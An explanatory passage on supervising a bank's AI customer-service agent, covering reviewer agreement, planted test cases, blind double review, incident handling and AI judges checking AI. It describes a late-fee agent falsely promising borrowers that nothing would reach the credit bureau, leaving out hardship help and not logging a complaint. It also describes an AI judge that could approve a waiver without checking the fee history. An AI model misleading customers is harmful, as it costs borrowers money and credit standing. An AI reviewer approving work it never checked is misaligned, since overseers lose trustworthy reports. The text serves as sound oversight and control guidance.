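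When violations are rare, one conversation can move kappa from moderate agreement to none. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of reviewers gave identical scores 97% of the time on one criterion, yet kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation passed. To get a useful figure, the bank should have its reviewers mark a set in which perhaps a third of the conversations contain violations.

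People agree fairly well on more balanced material. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people labeling chatbot responses as violations or not agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and an LLM judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). A bank shouldn't expect its LLM judge to agree with reviewers much more often than the reviewers agree with each other.

Disagreements between reviewers are useful for clarifying the scorecard. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of clinical AI conversations, two annotators disagreed on five of 60 cases, mostly about how strictly to read the criteria for escalation. A bank would settle such cases in a meeting and add each decision to its scorecard, for example that "money's a bit tight" counts as a sign of hardship.

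### Keeping reviewers alert

A bank can find out how many violations its reviewers miss by planting conversations with known violations in their queue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends this along with a limit on each reviewer's workload. If the queue exceeds the limit, the firm should slow the agent down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers.

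Planted cases also help with motivation. If p is the chance that the agent makes a mistake and q is the chance that the reviewer catches it, the accuracy of the final result is

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

If the AI's error rate is 0.2%, final accuracy is 100% with a perfect reviewer and 99.8% with one who never looks, so a bonus for accuracy would hardly distinguish them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers motivated grows without limit as the AI improves. If the firm instead plants 50 known errors a month for each reviewer to find, it can easily tell someone who catches 45 from someone who catches 30.

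Experts do better than chance at spotting planted errors, but they are far from perfect even when they know the AI might be wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI judge's scores for teaching videos and asked how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points out of five. A randomly chosen altered score had about a 77% chance of getting a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct one, compared with 50% for guessing.

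Real errors can be harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers to database questions. The checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the system as a whole stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The paper tested software, but a bank's human reviewers could also catch planted violations and miss real ones if the planted ones are crude inventions. The bank should instead plant real violations from past conversations, with the customers' details changed.

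It is less clear that planted cases make people more attentive. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) told people searching mammograms that they had missed cancers when they hadn't. After this false feedback, the searchers missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge helped in a letter-search task but not with mammograms. A bank should give its reviewers honest feedback and track both their misses and their false alarms.

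*Blind double review* means that two people mark the same conversations without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's, and a third settles any disagreement. It also gives an estimate of how many violations both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 violations and the other finds 28, with 24 in common. The second reviewer caught 80% of the first one's violations, so she probably caught about 80% of all violations, which puts the total at about 35. Together they found 34, so they probably missed one. The estimate is too low if some violations are hard for everyone to spot.

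Reviewing everything twice doubles the cost, so the bank might do it only for a random tenth of the sample and for every suspected serious violation. Reviewers can still consult the judge's verdict after recording their own. The experts in the teaching-video study scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, which then reduced their average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The second figure may understate their error, because the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments.

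### From a confirmed fault to its end

On 5 March, a reviewer confirms that the late-fee agent falsely promised the borrower that nothing would reach the credit bureau. The bank now has to assume that other borrowers heard the same thing.

The bank should contain the fault within hours, before anyone knows the cause. The manager on duty can have code insert the approved paragraph on credit records and route customers' follow-up questions to staff. Switching off the whole agent would also stop the promises, but it would leave thousands of customers waiting. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the power to pause a workflow, revoke access to a tool or roll back an action, as well as stop the agent. A manager will use a narrow switch sooner than one that shuts down customer service. The bank should also suspend the deletion of any records that might be relevant.

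Engineers then look for the cause. The trace shows that the policy search never found the credit-reporting rules. Suppose they discover that the search has missed that document since someone reorganised the knowledge base on 5 January. The agent had 40,000 late-fee conversations in those two months. If one in fifty contained the promise, about 800 borrowers heard it.

The look-back review has to find the conversations that contain this promise. The bank can write a question about the promise for its judge and run it on all 40,000 conversations. If the judge catches 95% of the promises and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, it will flag 1,152 conversations, 760 of them correctly. The 14 reviewers could read the flagged conversations in about a day.

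That still leaves 40 borrowers. The bank can find most of them by searching the traces for every conversation in which the agent mentioned credit records without retrieving the rules. It can then send all those borrowers a short letter explaining when it reports late payments. Some will have heard nothing false, but an accurate letter does them no harm. The bank should also check a sample of conversations from before 5 January, in case the fault is older than the engineers think.

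Staff should start by calling borrowers who have missed a payment since the promise but are not yet more than 30 days late, because they can still protect their credit records and a letter could arrive too late. Staff should also offer the borrower in our example the hardship help that the agent left out, and open the complaint it failed to log.

Compensation should put each borrower in the position she would have been in if the agent had told the truth, which is how the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service generally approaches a firm's mistakes. For someone who skipped a payment because of the promise, that could mean refunding the late fee and extra interest, and asking the credit bureau to amend the entry if the rules on accurate reporting allow it. Borrowers shouldn't have to prove they relied on the promise, because few could. The bank made the mistake, so it should let our borrower keep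 the $35 from the second waiver.

A UK bank must tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, which probably includes a fault that misled 800 borrowers. US brokers must report certain widespread or significant violations to FINRA within 30 days of concluding that they occurred. A US bank may have no fixed deadline for a fault like this one, but it would be wise to tell its examiners before they learn of it from complaints.

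Finally, the bank repairs the search and adds the conversation to its regression tests, including a version in which the search fails and the agent has to say that it doesn't know. The bank can also add the conversation to the planted cases. To confirm the repair, reviewers might read the next 300 conversations about credit records. If none contains the promise, it very probably occurs in fewer than 1% of such conversations, and a named manager can close the incident.

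### Should AI supervise AI?

Some firms will want AI to do nearly all the checking while people audit the results. People can't be the main check on a million conversations a month, and the evidence on rare faults suggests that they would be a poor one. Unlike human reviewers, an LLM judge doesn't become less accurate through boredom as the day goes on.

But an AI reviewer can also approve something without checking it, so the bank should record what its judge looks up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured a Claude model's checking effort this way, using software to count each line of a company's accounts that the model looked up while reviewing financial briefs for planted errors. If the bank's judge approves a waiver without opening the fee history, code can reject the verdict and require the look-up. Violations that judges miss because they share the agent's blind spots are harder to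 deal with.

A firm depends less on AI if it also uses ordinary human review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food-benefit programme. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing just the flagged cases, and 25 reached it when ordinary review was added. With perfect flagging, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Although this was a simulation, it supports having people read some unflagged cases.

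One reason to keep people on individual decisions is accountability, since a customer who loses her home can reasonably expect a person to have considered her case. People can also recognise circumstances that no one foresaw when writing the policy. But a reviewer with 20 seconds per case provides neither benefit, and their approval may reassure managers who would otherwise have built a better check.

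Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible actions and keep stronger controls on high-stakes ones, which seems right. For the late-fee agent, code can enforce the waiver limit, and an LLM judge can screen every conversation. People should decide whether to refuse a hardship plan or reject a complaint, because a wrong answer could do lasting harm and there are few enough cases for them to consider each one properly. They should also label the random samples and control the off switch, because the bank most needs both when its AI is wrong.

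Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving a share of decisions for people so that they keep their skills. If staff handled 2% of the late-fee conversations from start to finish, that would be 400 a month, enough to keep a small team in practice in case someone has to switch the agent off.
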